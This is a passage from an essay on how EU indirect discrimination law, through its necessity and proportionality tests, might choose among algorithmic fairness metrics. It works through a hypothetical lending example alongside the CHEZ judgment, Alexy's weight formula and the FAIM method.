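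Claimants will struggle to discover this. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that someone refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. Hacker thinks victims cannot prove their case without access to the data and the algorithm, which they generally lack. The bank has to produce the evidence once the burden of proof has shifted, but a claimant who can't examine the test data will still find it hard to challenge an accuracy figure.

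A court should therefore ask for more than that figure. The bank could first produce documents from before the dispute that state its aim and explain its label and cut-off. It should also check the label against independent evidence. Amazon, for instance, could have compared its past hiring decisions with work samples that assessors marked without knowing the applicants' names.

The bank would then need recent results for each group, along with results from a simpler method. If the model predicts no better than the bank's old rule of thumb, its accuracy is a poor reason to accept a larger disparity. The bank would also need to repeat these checks. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that EU rules on profiling air passengers and German rules on risk management in tax administration already require regular reviews.

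Refused applicants are the hardest to assess. Under Policy 1, the bank never lends to applicants in the middle band, so it would not find out if their repayment rate rose from 50 to 90 per cent. Policy 2 would provide some evidence because it approves 180 of these applicants at random, but only from group B.

A bank that preferred Policy 1 could still lend to a small random sample of middle-band applicants from both groups. At the current repayment rate, 100 such loans would lose about 15,000 on average and let the bank estimate the rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. That loss is large compared with a profit of 65,000, but the bank could spread the loans over several years.

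## Necessity: whether one metric is a less discriminatory means than another

Almost any measure passes the suitability test, so the bank's case probably depends on necessity. Tobler notes that the Court of Justice limits defendants to what is strictly necessary. A court therefore has to compare the bank's policy with less discriminatory alternatives, and this comparison seems to be the part of the legal test most likely to rank the metrics. If one metric always served the bank's aim equally well with less harm to group B, the court would have to prefer it.

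### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose something close to a ranking of fairness metrics in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a metric bias-preserving if a system that predicts its labels perfectly is guaranteed to satisfy it, and bias-transforming otherwise.

In the loan example, a perfect predictor would approve the 800 people in group A and the 600 in group B who would repay. Both groups would have a true positive rate and PPV of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero. The system would satisfy equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, but approval rates would be 80 and 60 per cent. Whatever made group B less likely to repay would also make its members less likely to be approved, and only demographic parity would reveal this.

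They apply this definition to 20 metrics from a 2018 review by Verma and Rubin and count 13 as bias-preserving. Eleven of these, including calibration, qualify unconditionally. The other two, one of which is ignoring the protected characteristic, qualify only if perfect predictions are possible without using it. The seven bias-transforming metrics include demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and several causal metrics, which model how a characteristic such as sex affects other facts about a person.

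Equalised odds is mathematically a form of conditional demographic parity that conditions on the label. Engineers can adopt it without noticing that they have chosen to condition on the label, which is the main criticism in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*.

Its leading example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to predict A-level grades when the pandemic prevented exams in 2020. The algorithm matched grades to each school's earlier results, so it capped the grades of strong pupils at schools that had done badly. This disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. The algorithm worked if judged only by how well it reproduced the historical pattern.

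### The argument from less infringing means

The legal argument has five steps:

1. A system that satisfies a bias-preserving metric carries past inequality into new decisions.
2. If that inequality is unjustified, using the system is prima facie indirect discrimination, and the defendant has to justify it.
3. The justification fails if a "less infringing" means would achieve the same aim.
4. Bias-transforming metrics are less infringing because they are better at promoting substantive equality.
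5. Bias-preserving metrics are therefore rarely necessary.

Substantive equality means correcting for people's unequal starting positions, whereas formal equality means treating like cases alike. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, citing many legal scholars and judgments. They find it hard to imagine a case under EU law in which a bias-preserving metric would be the less infringing choice.

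If the argument works, it comes close to selecting a metric. The bank could no longer defend Policy 1 by citing predictive parity, or Policy 2 by citing equal opportunity, which would leave demographic parity and conditional demographic parity as the main candidates.

Their practical advice is more cautious. They say that bias-preserving metrics are not illegal, but that anyone who uses one to make decisions should prepare a justification in advance. They also offer a checklist:

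1. Is the metric only for diagnosing disparities, rather than for making decisions about people? If so, either kind is acceptable.
2. Does the system make decisions in an area with unacceptable historical inequality? Developers should assume that it does unless they can show otherwise, or a court has already found the disparity justified. If it does not, either kind is acceptable.
3. Does the local law promote only formal equality? If so, either kind is acceptable.
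4. Does the local law promote substantive equality? If so, they recommend a bias-transforming metric.

A European bank would probably reach the fourth question and answer yes. There are exceptions, such as when developers know the labels exactly, as with a biopsy result. Wachter and colleagues also warn that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could give loans to people who cannot repay them, and so cause more bankruptcies in the group it was meant to help.

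### Testing the argument

The first step is true of a perfect predictor, but real systems make mistakes, which can widen or narrow the gap in the labels. In the loan example, the base rates are 20 points apart. Policy 1 satisfies predictive parity and widens the gap to 30 points in approval rates, while Policy 2 satisfies equal opportunity and narrows it to 12, even though both metrics are bias-preserving. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* treats the choice between bias-preserving metrics as an engineering decision about how to balance errors, but in this example the choice changes the number of loans group B receives by 180.

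The second step requires too little of the claimant, who would need to show only that significant disparity has existed historically in an area such as employment or lending. Under the directives, the test is whether this particular provision puts the group at a disadvantage, and a history of unequal lending elsewhere is weak evidence about this bank's cut-off. The claimant against Policy 1 doesn't need historical evidence anyway, because approval rates of 80 and 50 per cent are enough to show disadvantage.

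It also matters whether the labels are wrong, as Amazon's may have been, or accurately record an injustice. Suppose people in group B repay loans less often because employers underpay them. The low pay is unjust, but it makes repayment harder, and lending them more money doesn't raise their wages.

The fourth step has the most serious problems. A less discriminatory measure must still achieve the aim. If the bank's aim is to limit defaults, Policy 3 achieves it less well than Policy 1, because it leads to more than twice as many defaults. Policy 3 may still be the better policy overall, but the bank could reasonably deny that it achieves the same aim.

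Wachter and colleagues say that bias-transforming metrics are less infringing because they let the decision-maker choose which inequalities a system should keep. But a bank can choose badly. If it conditions on score band, Policy 1 satisfies conditional demographic parity, and so satisfies both a bias-preserving metric and a bias-transforming one. They would expect the bank to defend its choice of score band in public. That is reasonable, but then the outcome depends on that defence rather than on the type of metric.

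Substantive equality does not settle which metric is better either. Policy 2 arguably promotes it by giving creditworthy people in group B the same chance of a loan as those in group A, and Policy 3 arguably does so by giving the groups equal shares of the loans. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* acknowledges that scholars disagree about what substantive equality requires in practice, and that courts have set out specific active duties only in a few narrow cases, such as reasonable accommodation for disabled people.

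*Kalliri* comes close to providing the missing counterexample. The Court of Justice preferred tests of physical ability to a height rule, and these tests were a less discriminatory and better way of finding people who could do the job. If men passed them at a higher rate than women, the tests would violate demographic parity. But if the tests measured ability accurately, they would select fit women and fit men at the same rate, which satisfies equal opportunity with fitness as the label.

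### Many models with the same accuracy

The alternatives a court compares are therefore whole systems, each of which may satisfy several metrics or none. Researchers in the United States have studied how to find such alternatives. Under disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, a claimant can win even if the defendant justifies the practice, by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

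*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists. Developers make many small choices, such as which data to include, how to fill in missing values and which random numbers to start from. Each combination produces a slightly different model. Many of these models make the same number of mistakes, but about different people, so the gap in approval rates between groups can vary from model to model. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

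*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes two forms of model multiplicity. In procedural multiplicity, equally accurate models work differently internally but may reach the same outcomes. In predictive multiplicity, models are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, and only these disagreements can change who gets a loan.

For example, the bank's three policies are equally accurate. If accuracy were the only measure, the bank could replace Policy 1 with Policy 3, which has no gap in approval rates, and lose nothing. The bank would object that accuracy does not reflect the high cost of defaults.

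Black and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They want companies to justify their definition of performance, because each requirement added to it leaves fewer models that count as equally good. This bank could probably justify its definition from its own accounts.

A dispute over the online lender Upstart shows how hard it can be to agree on a definition. Upstart let an independent monitor examine its lending model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor tried every possible subset of the model's inputs and adjusted the model's settings. It treated any model within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure as equally good, and several of these models had smaller disparities.

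Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to decide whether two models perform comparably. By then the work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

American law doesn't settle how much performance a company must give up. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal housing department has rejected that standard for housing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau objected to how Honda's and Toyota's finance companies let car dealers add to interest rates, and identified three alternatives, each of which would have cost the lenders some revenue. Even a looser standard might not help a claimant who proposes Policy 2, because that policy would cost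 the bank about two-fifths of its profit.

### The duty to search

American claimants usually have to find the less discriminatory alternative themselves. Black and colleagues would instead require companies to show that they had searched reasonably for one before deploying a model. Companies have the data and the engineers, and they already compare many models when they look for the most accurate one.

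This proposal may fit EU law better than American law, because an EU defendant already has to prove necessity once the burden of proof shifts. The American housing department made claimants prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, partly so that neither side would have to prove a negative. An EU bank has to prove that no milder measure would work as well, which is very close to proving a negative, and a documented search for alternatives is the obvious evidence. The search would probably not be a complete defence, because indirect discrimination doesn't depend on fault.

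Black and colleagues think that a company should at least make any change that pays for itself, which could include collecting more information about applicants if the gain in accuracy covers the cost. The company should be willing to spend more when the disparity is worse. Changing the label that the model predicts can also help. Researchers using American tax data reduced disparate impact without new data by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was any fraud.

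### Adding rent records to the loan example

Suppose the bank can obtain applicants' rent records, and that these split each group's middle band in half. Of the people who have paid their rent reliably, 90 per cent would repay a loan, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The bank now approves the high band and the reliable payers in the middle band in both groups, which adds 80 people in group A and 150 in group B.

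| | Group A, Policy 1 | Group B, Policy 1 | Group A, rent records | Group B, rent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% | 88% | 65% |
| TPR | 90% | 75% | 99% | 97.5% |
| FPR | 40% | 12.5% | 44% | 16.25% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions | 16% | 20% | 9.6% | 8% |

Profit rises from 65,000 to 76,500. The bank needs records only for the 460 people in the middle bands, so it gains overall if the records cost less than 25 per person. It still uses one rule for everybody, and everyone whom Policy 1 approves still gets a loan. Policy 1 now looks unnecessary. The bank can't claim that it has to refuse group B's creditworthy middle-band applicants to limit defaults, because it could identify most of them and keep defaults at 10 per cent of loans.

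The example deliberately uses idealised records. Real records would be less informative and might not exist for people who live with relatives. If such people were more common in group B, the records could help group A more than group B.

Better information also makes it more expensive to equalise the metrics completely by lending more to group B. To close the remaining 1.5-point gap in true positive rates, the bank would have to approve another 90 people with poor rent records, of whom 81 would default, at a cost of 31,500. To match group A's new approval rate of 88 per cent, it would have to lend to 230 more people in group B, which would turn its profit of 76,500 into a loss of 8,000, whereas Policy 3 made a profit. Once the bank knows who is likely to default, it is harder for a claimant to argue that equal approval rates serve the same aim.

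### How far the bank has to look

A bank could say that it had looked for a better model and failed to find one, or that none could exist. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, examine both excuses. They measure discrimination by the gap in approval rates and define a model's usefulness to the company as TPR − λ × FPR, where λ reflects how costly false positives are. They prove that, on a known population, some decision rule has no gap and is at least as useful as the existing one exactly when the existing rule's usefulness is no higher than:

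1 − (the smaller of N<sub>A</sub>/R and λ × N<sub>B</sub>/D) × gap in base rates

N<sub>A</sub> and N<sub>B</sub> are the sizes of groups A and B, and A has the higher base rate. R is the number of people who would repay and D the number who would not. With the bank's profits and losses, λ is about 1.71 and the threshold is 0.86. Policy 1 scores 0.46 and the rent-record policy 0.55, both below the threshold, so the bank cannot claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable.

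This gives a claimant only limited support. The rule that reaches the threshold requires perfect knowledge of who is creditworthy, and it lends to 600 creditworthy people in each group, so it turns away 200 creditworthy people in group A. If group A's approval rate had to stay at 80 per cent, even a bank with perfect knowledge could earn only 60,000 with equal approval rates, which is less than it earns under Policy 1. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the rules in their theorem may not be available in practice. They also point out that an alternative defined only by the company's needs and the gap between groups can leave customers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group.

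Finding the least discriminatory model is also an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. But Laufer and colleagues show that, with full information about the population, a company can quickly get as close as it likes to the best answer. So if the law requires a company to adopt an alternative only when it is significantly better, the computing difficulty is a poor excuse for not finding it.

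Hindsight is a bigger problem. Once a model has been used, a claimant can test thousands of alternatives on the people who applied, and some will look better by luck. The company could not have known in advance which ones. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose counting an alternative only if one could reasonably project that it would be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

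One study tested a simple search for less discriminatory models on two public datasets. The researchers retrained standard models with different random choices, compared up to 100 versions at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data, and checked it on another. In the Adult dataset, which is used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, the gap shrank by an average of 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Random forests also became slightly more useful, but logistic regression became less so. In the much smaller German Credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement.

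The search often passed over the model that later turned out to have the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing companies for rejecting such a model. Black and colleagues think a rejected model might be evidence that a company knew of a fairer option and refused it. A court could reconcile these views by looking at what the company's tests showed when it rejected the model.

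*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) works out when a company can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The company sets the cost of training one more model and the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, and it can stop when the expected improvement from another model is worth less than the training cost. If a model costs €500 to train and the company values each percentage point at €5,000, it can stop once it expects to gain less than a tenth of a point. The paper's algorithm gives an upper limit on that expected gain that holds with high probability, and the company could show this limit to a court.

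On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. This helps a bank that worries about having to search forever. But retraining a model on the bank's existing data would never have uncovered the rent records. Hays and colleagues note that their procedure covers only one part of a search, and that a company could then put its effort elsewhere. A bank that had trained a thousand versions of its old score would still have to explain why it hadn't looked for better data.

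### Less discriminatory by which measure

All of these methods need someone to decide what counts as less discriminatory. Black and colleagues use gaps in selection rates because American disparate impact law does. Hays and colleagues do the same in their main application, but their algorithm accepts any bounded measure, so it can't help a court choose one. The choice affects even the rent-record policy, which looks so clearly better than Policy 1:

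| Measure | Policy 1 | Rent records | Disadvantage to group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 30 points | 23 points | Smaller |
| Gap in TPR | 15 points | 1.5 points | Smaller |
| Group B's refusal rate compared with group A's | 2.5 times | 2.9 times | Larger |
| Group B's share of refused applicants | 71.4% | 74.5% | Larger |
| Demographic disparity | 33.0 points | 32.0 points | Slightly smaller |

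The gap in false positive rates also grows, from 27.5 to 27.75 points. An engineer who had to minimise that gap, or a lawyer who looked only at refusals, could conclude that the rent records made things worse. The refusal figures worsen because refusals fall proportionately more in group A, from 200 to 120, than in group B, from 500 to 350.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects, so neither group can lose accuracy. The paper also sets out a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists, since a regulator has only limited data. If accuracy means the share of right decisions and fairness means a small gap in that share between the groups, the rent-record policy qualifies easily,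 but the definition cannot distinguish between the bank's original Policies 1, 2 and 3. All three get 16 per cent of decisions wrong in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

A court could reject Policy 1 without choosing between these measures. If the bank uses rent records, more people in both groups get loans, nobody loses one, and the bank earns more, so it is hard to see a legitimate reason for keeping Policy 1. The necessity test therefore works well for excluding a policy when an alternative serves the bank's aim at least as well and clearly leaves the protected group better off.

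Other comparisons are less clear. With the same records, the bank could approve 650 people in each group. It would earn 65,000, the same as under Policy 1, and the gap in approval rates would disappear. But compared with approving everyone who is likely to repay, this policy refuses 230 more people in group A, gives nobody in group B an extra loan and cuts group A's true positive rate to 73 per cent. The case law against levelling down gives a court good reason to reject it, even though it is the ideal alternative on a definition based only on profit and approval rates.

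Policy 1 and its replacement both satisfy predictive parity and violate demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The necessity test can therefore require the bank to use rent records without determining which metric it must satisfy.

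## Proportionality in the narrow sense: weighing one group's loss against the aim

Suppose the bank cannot get rent records, and no other model would limit defaults as well as Policy 1 while harming group B less. Policy 1 then passes the necessity test, but a court can still ask whether the harm to group B is excessive compared with the aim. This is the only step at which the court could make the bank give up part of its aim, for instance by requiring Policy 2 despite its higher defaults.

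Tobler finds that in most cases the Court of Justice does not address proportionality in the narrow sense, and that the same is true in other fields of EU law, such as the free movement of capital. The interests of the people affected do sometimes come up elsewhere in the Court's reasoning.

### *CHEZ*: electricity meters out of reach

The main exception is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ installed meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In other districts it installed them at 1.70 metres.

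Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, thought her bills were too high and could not check her meter. Customers could ask the company in writing to send a vehicle with a lifting platform so staff could read the meter, or pay for a second meter at home.

If CHEZ had acted for reasons relating to ethnic origin, this would be direct discrimination. The judges left that question to the Bulgarian court, but explained how to apply the justification test if the discrimination was indirect. They accepted the company's aims, such as preventing fraud, and thought putting the meters out of reach would probably stop people tampering with them. But the company could not prove the tampering just by calling it "common knowledge".

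To assess necessity, the Bulgarian court had to find out whether a milder measure would work. It had already mentioned press reports about meters that companies can read remotely and that send an alert if someone tampers with them. Bulgaria's equality body said that other electricity companies had moved their meters back to a normal height. *When all people in district are victims* (2015), a commentary by Nikolova's counsel, adds that customers paid 95 per cent of charges in another majority-Roma district, where the supplier EVN had lowered the meters some years earlier.

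The judges then considered what should happen if nothing milder worked as well. They told the Bulgarian court to take three things into account:

- Customers have a legitimate interest in receiving electricity without offensive or stigmatising conditions.
- The practice was compulsory, had lasted for years and covered everyone in the district, although most residents had apparently done nothing wrong and were not responsible for those who had.
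- Customers also have a legitimate interest in checking their consumption regularly, which EU energy law encourages.

It appeared to the judges that CHEZ could not justify the practice, because the disadvantages seemed disproportionate to its aims. However, they left the final assessment to the Bulgarian court, which never made one. Open Society Foundations, whose lawyers represented Nikolova, reports in *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity* that the company agreed to change the meters before the court gave judgment. In February 2016 the company began installing accessible smart meters for more than 900 households.

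The Court of Justice still leaves such decisions to national courts. *Prohibition of discrimination* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises a ruling on a Danish law that aims to reduce the share of public family housing in certain areas. One criterion for choosing these areas is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents. *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026) criticises the judgment and notes that the Danish court must make the final decision.

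In *CHEZ*, the judges took a fairly firm view of the balance without measuring anything. The harms that concerned them most were the stigma and suspicion cast on a whole district, which no standard fairness metric would have recorded.

Policy 1 similarly refuses people in the middle band, half of whom would repay, because others with the same score default. But the height of a meter in Dupnitsa depended entirely on where the customer lived, whereas a credit score can reflect the applicant's own record. Unlike the meters, a refusal is also not on public display. *CHEZ* would be more useful against a bank that lowered the scores of everyone in certain neighbourhoods.

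### A bookshop that charges Roma more

*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) applies the whole test to an imaginary online bookshop that sets prices by the customer's location to increase its profit. As a result, people in mainly Roma streets pay 20 per cent more on average, although the shop did not intend this.

Paying more is a disadvantage, so the shop has to justify its prices. Increasing profit may count as a legitimate aim, because it is lawful and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. But the Court of Justice has never explicitly accepted this aim, which may be too vague. Varying prices does increase profit, so the practice is suitable. Necessity is less certain. The shop would find it harder to prove if its competitors charged everyone the same, and it may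 lack the data on ethnic origin needed to compare alternatives.

At the last step, both sides can rely on the Charter, which also protects consumers and prohibits discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that a price difference is more problematic if it amounts to hundreds of euros, affects necessities such as staple foods, or comes from a company with a monopoly. A 20 per cent difference on a €15 book is €3, so the shop might have a reasonable case, but a lender that added 20 per cent to the cost of a mortgage would have a much weaker one.

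These factors show which cases are more serious, but they don't set the limit. Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that "judges have some leeway to decide either way" and that the balance between business needs and equality is largely a political question. Hinsch similarly leaves the limit on individual burdens to common sense and a fair political process.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a weight formula to give this kind of weighing a clearer structure. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes it as a reply to critics who said balancing is not a rational method. Alexy developed the formula for conflicts between constitutional rights, and the judges in *CHEZ* did not use it.

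Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, compares two principles, numbered 1 and 2 here:

Weight of principle 1 relative to principle 2 = (I<sub>1</sub> × W<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>1</sub>) / (I<sub>2</sub> × W<sub>2</sub> × R<sub>2</sub>)

- I is the seriousness of the interference. A light interference counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. I<sub>1</sub> is the harm that the measure does to principle 1, and I<sub>2</sub> is the harm that principle 2 would suffer without the measure.
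- W is the principle's importance in general. Life matters more than property, for example, but often the two values of W are equal and cancel out.
- R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. It is 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.

The measure is disproportionate if the result is above 1, because principle 1 then prevails, and justified if the result is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the principles are tied and the decision-maker is free to choose.

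One of Alexy's examples is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay damages, and the Federal Constitutional Court considered this a serious interference with free expression. It considered the first insult a moderate harm at most, so the damages for it were disproportionate (4/2 = 2 in Alexy's formula). It considered the second insult a serious harm, equal in weight to the interference with expression, so the damages for it stood.

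In the bank example, principle 1 is equal treatment of group B and principle 2 is the freedom to conduct a business. Policy 1 refuses 150 people in group B and 80 in group A who would repay. Policy 2 would cost the bank 27,000, or 42 per cent of its profit, and Policy 3 45,000, or 69 per cent. If the principles are equally important and the facts are certain, only the seriousness of each harm matters. The table below compares three ways a judge might grade the harms.

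| | Harm to group B under Policy 1 | Loss to the bank under Policy 2 | Policy 1 against Policy 2 | Loss to the bank under Policy 3 | Policy 1 against Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Serious (4) | Moderate (2) | 2: disproportionate | Serious (4) | 1: tie |
| Judge Y | Moderate (2) | Serious (4) | 0.5: justified | Serious (4) | 0.5: justified |
| Judge Z | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | 1: tie | Serious (4) | 0.5: justified |

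Judge X would reject Policy 1 and Judge Y would uphold it, although they agree on every figure. Both can give respectable reasons. Judge X might point out that the bank refuses a quarter of the creditworthy people in group B, and that they may have nowhere else to borrow. Judge Y might reply that they could borrow from other banks, and that 90 more people in group B would default under Policy 2. The groups' history could also matter if the court followed Advocate General Kokott's suggestion in *YS v NK* that a rule needs less justification when it does not worsen an existing inequality.

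The loan figures do not show where the bank should stop either. Policy 2 gives loans to 90 more creditworthy people in group B and Policy 3 to 150 more, at a cost to the bank of 300 per person under both policies. If avoiding one wrongful refusal is worth 300, the bank should adopt Policy 3; otherwise it should stay with Policy 1.

The same calculation applies to the 80 creditworthy people whom the bank refuses in group A. If the bank approved the middle band in both groups, it would lose 4,000 overall. A judge could choose Policy 2 because it treats creditworthy people in both groups equally, but equal opportunity is based on that same idea, so the judge would already have chosen a metric. A judge could also decide that each further loss hurts the bank more than the last, but would then have to say at what point the losses become too great.

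### Whether the two sides share a scale

The legal scholars Stavros Tsakyrakis and Francisco Urbina object to balancing more generally, because it seems to need a common scale for things that have none. Tsakyrakis thinks balancing makes contested moral judgements look like measurements. Urbina argues that if each option is better in a different respect, and no measure covers both, there may be no answer as to which is better overall. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing of this kind to asking whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy.

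*How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* applies the objection to Alexy's arithmetic. An ordinal scale only ranks things, as when a judge calls one harm serious and another moderate. A ratio scale also shows how many times greater one harm is than another. Multiplying and dividing require a ratio scale, and it is doubtful that constitutional values can be measured on one.

The numbers assigned to the grades can change the outcome of the bank's case even when the judge's view of the facts stays the same. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a judge might call the harm to group B serious but only plausible (4 × ½ = 2) and the bank's loss moderate and certain (2 × 1 = 2), which is a tie. If the grades counted as 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the ratio of weighted harm to weighted loss would be 0.75 and the bank would win. If they counted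 as 1, 3 and 9, the ratio would be 1.5 and the bank would lose.

One reply is that people can compare things without measuring them. If Policy 2 cost the bank only 500, hardly anyone would need a common scale to decide that refusing another 90 creditworthy people was worse. *CHEZ* may be a similar case. Alexy's formula also needs only an ordinal scale when the principles are equally important and the facts equally certain, because the more serious harm then always prevails.

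Alexy (2015) replies that judges compare the two interests indirectly, by the weight each has "from the perspective of constitutional law". This shared perspective explains how a judge can compare a refused loan with a lost profit, but the judge still has to grade how serious each one is. Judges can use the formula to check whether a conclusion follows from those grades, and to use it they must state the grades openly, so that other people can challenge them.

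*Una vez más* criticises the formula on a different ground, arguing that the principles Alexy expresses in it only limit a decision-maker's discretion and do not show which option to prefer. On that view, a court could use weighing to exclude Policy 1 if the harm to group B were clearly disproportionate, but it would have no basis for choosing between the remaining policies.

### FAIM: a weighted mix of metrics

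If the law requires a balance between competing interests, the bank could perhaps partly satisfy several metrics. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to do this, the Fair Interpolation Method (FAIM). Its co-authors include Philipp Hacker, who had earlier warned that machine learning makes it easier for companies to justify indirect discrimination.

FAIM combines the three conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible: calibration, balance for people who have the predicted outcome, and balance for people who do not. It adjusts the scores of an existing model in four steps:

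1. For calibration, replace each score with the share of people in that group who received it and had the outcome. If 55 per cent of group B's applicants with a score of 0.40 repaid, the new score is 0.55.
2. For balance among people who did not have the outcome, look at how their scores are spread in each group. Find a spread in between, and work out how the scores in each group would have to move to match it.
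3. Do the same for people who did have the outcome.
4. Choose three weights that add up to 1, use them to blend the three sets of adjusted scores for each group, and convert the original scores into the blended ones.

The second, third and fourth steps use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Here, that means keeping the total squared distance that scores move as small as possible. Doing so keeps people in the same order, so the method can match them by rank.

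Suppose the score at the 40th percentile of group B would be 0.50 if the bank cared only about calibration, 0.58 if it cared only about balance among people who would repay, and 0.62 if it cared only about balance among people who would default. Weighting these scores by 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 gives an applicant at that percentile 0.546, while weighting them equally gives 0.567. If the cut-off is 0.55, the bank refuses the applicant under the first weighting and approves them under the second.

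The bank in the loan example could not use FAIM as it stands, because the method is unsuitable for a model with only three or four possible scores. The bank would need a more detailed score.

#### Tests on simulated loans, COMPAS and Zalando

Zehlike and colleagues first simulated 100,000 loan applicants in two groups. Their model greatly overestimated one group's creditworthiness and underestimated the other's. The table below shows the results of applying FAIM with different weights.

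| Weighting | Creditworthy people refused: advantaged group | Creditworthy people refused: disadvantaged group | Uncreditworthy people approved: advantaged group | Uncreditworthy people approved: disadvantaged group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2% | 99.0% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Calibration only | 3.2% | 55.7% | 56.0% | 3.2% | 88.5% |
| Balance for creditworthy people only | 0.1% | 38.9% | 91.8% | 7.4% | 86.5% |
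| Balance for uncreditworthy people only | 7.3% | 66.6% | 39.2% | 1.6% | 87.9% |
| Equal weights | 3.2% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 5.7% | 88.3% |

Every weighting made the model more accurate, which is unsurprising because the original was badly skewed. Large gaps in error rates remained, even when all the weight was on closing one of them. Changing the weights also had uneven effects. For the advantaged group, equal weights gave the same error rates as calibration alone.

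In the COMPAS data, FAIM made very little difference overall, because it changed the risk category only for some people close to the cut-off. When the researchers compared men and women, the only people who changed category had scored 5, the lowest score that counted as high risk. Giving all the weight to calibration moved the women with this score to low risk and left the men at high risk. The other three weightings moved everyone with this score to low risk, and accuracy for them rose from 47 to 53 per cent. The researchers recommended abandoning the model, since it "seems futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing".

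The third test used product rankings from Zalando, the online fashion retailer where several of the researchers worked. The two groups were products from well-known brands and products from little-known ones, and a product counted as relevant if enough of the customers who saw it clicked on it. The original ranking missed 76 per cent of the relevant products from well-known brands and 99 per cent of those from little-known ones.

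With all the weight on balance for relevant products, the gap narrowed from 23 to 9 points, but partly because the ranking now missed 80 per cent of the relevant products from well-known brands. With all the weight on calibration, the gap widened to 42 points, but the ranking missed 81 per cent of the relevant products from little-known brands, the lowest share under any weighting. Equal weights helped both groups and left a gap of 17 points. Someone who wanted equality would therefore choose different weights from someone who wanted more exposure for little-known brands.

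#### The legal argument for partial satisfaction

Zehlike and colleagues argue that discrimination law does not explicitly favour any metric, and that lawyers usually resolve a conflict between rights by partly realising each. Because the law cannot require the impossible, it has to accept reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. If a gap remains, the bank would have to show that the harm is proportionate, given its reasons for prioritising the other criteria. They add that if the law requires a balance, a bank that pursued only one criterion might even be discriminating unjustifiably.

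*Mangold*, an age discrimination case that Tobler quotes, offers some support for this. The Court of Justice said that proportionality requires any exception to an individual right to reconcile equal treatment with the aim pursued, "so far as is possible". FAIM, however, reconciles three versions of equality with one another rather than with an aim. In *CHEZ*, the judges asked only whether the harm was excessive. A bank could pass that test without satisfying any of the three criteria to a particular degree, or fail it despite satisfying each of them in part.

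FAIM also leaves out demographic parity. All three of its criteria depend on the label, so the bank must decide to trust its repayment records before using FAIM. Zehlike and colleagues accept this limit and recommend other methods, such as statistical parity, where the label does not allow a meaningful comparison between groups. Their example is the h-index, a measure of researchers' publications and citations that is biased against women.

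#### Where the weights come from

Zehlike and colleagues call the choice of weights "deeply normative". They suggest starting with a weight of one third for each criterion and adjusting for the severity of possible harms, the priorities of the people involved and any legal constraints. For ordinary hiring, they propose weights of 0.5 for balance among qualified candidates, 0.3 for balance among unqualified ones and 0.2 for calibration, because unfairly rejecting people probably does more harm than hiring a few who are less suitable. For a unique senior post, they would raise the weight for balance among unqualified candidates to 0.6 or 0.7.

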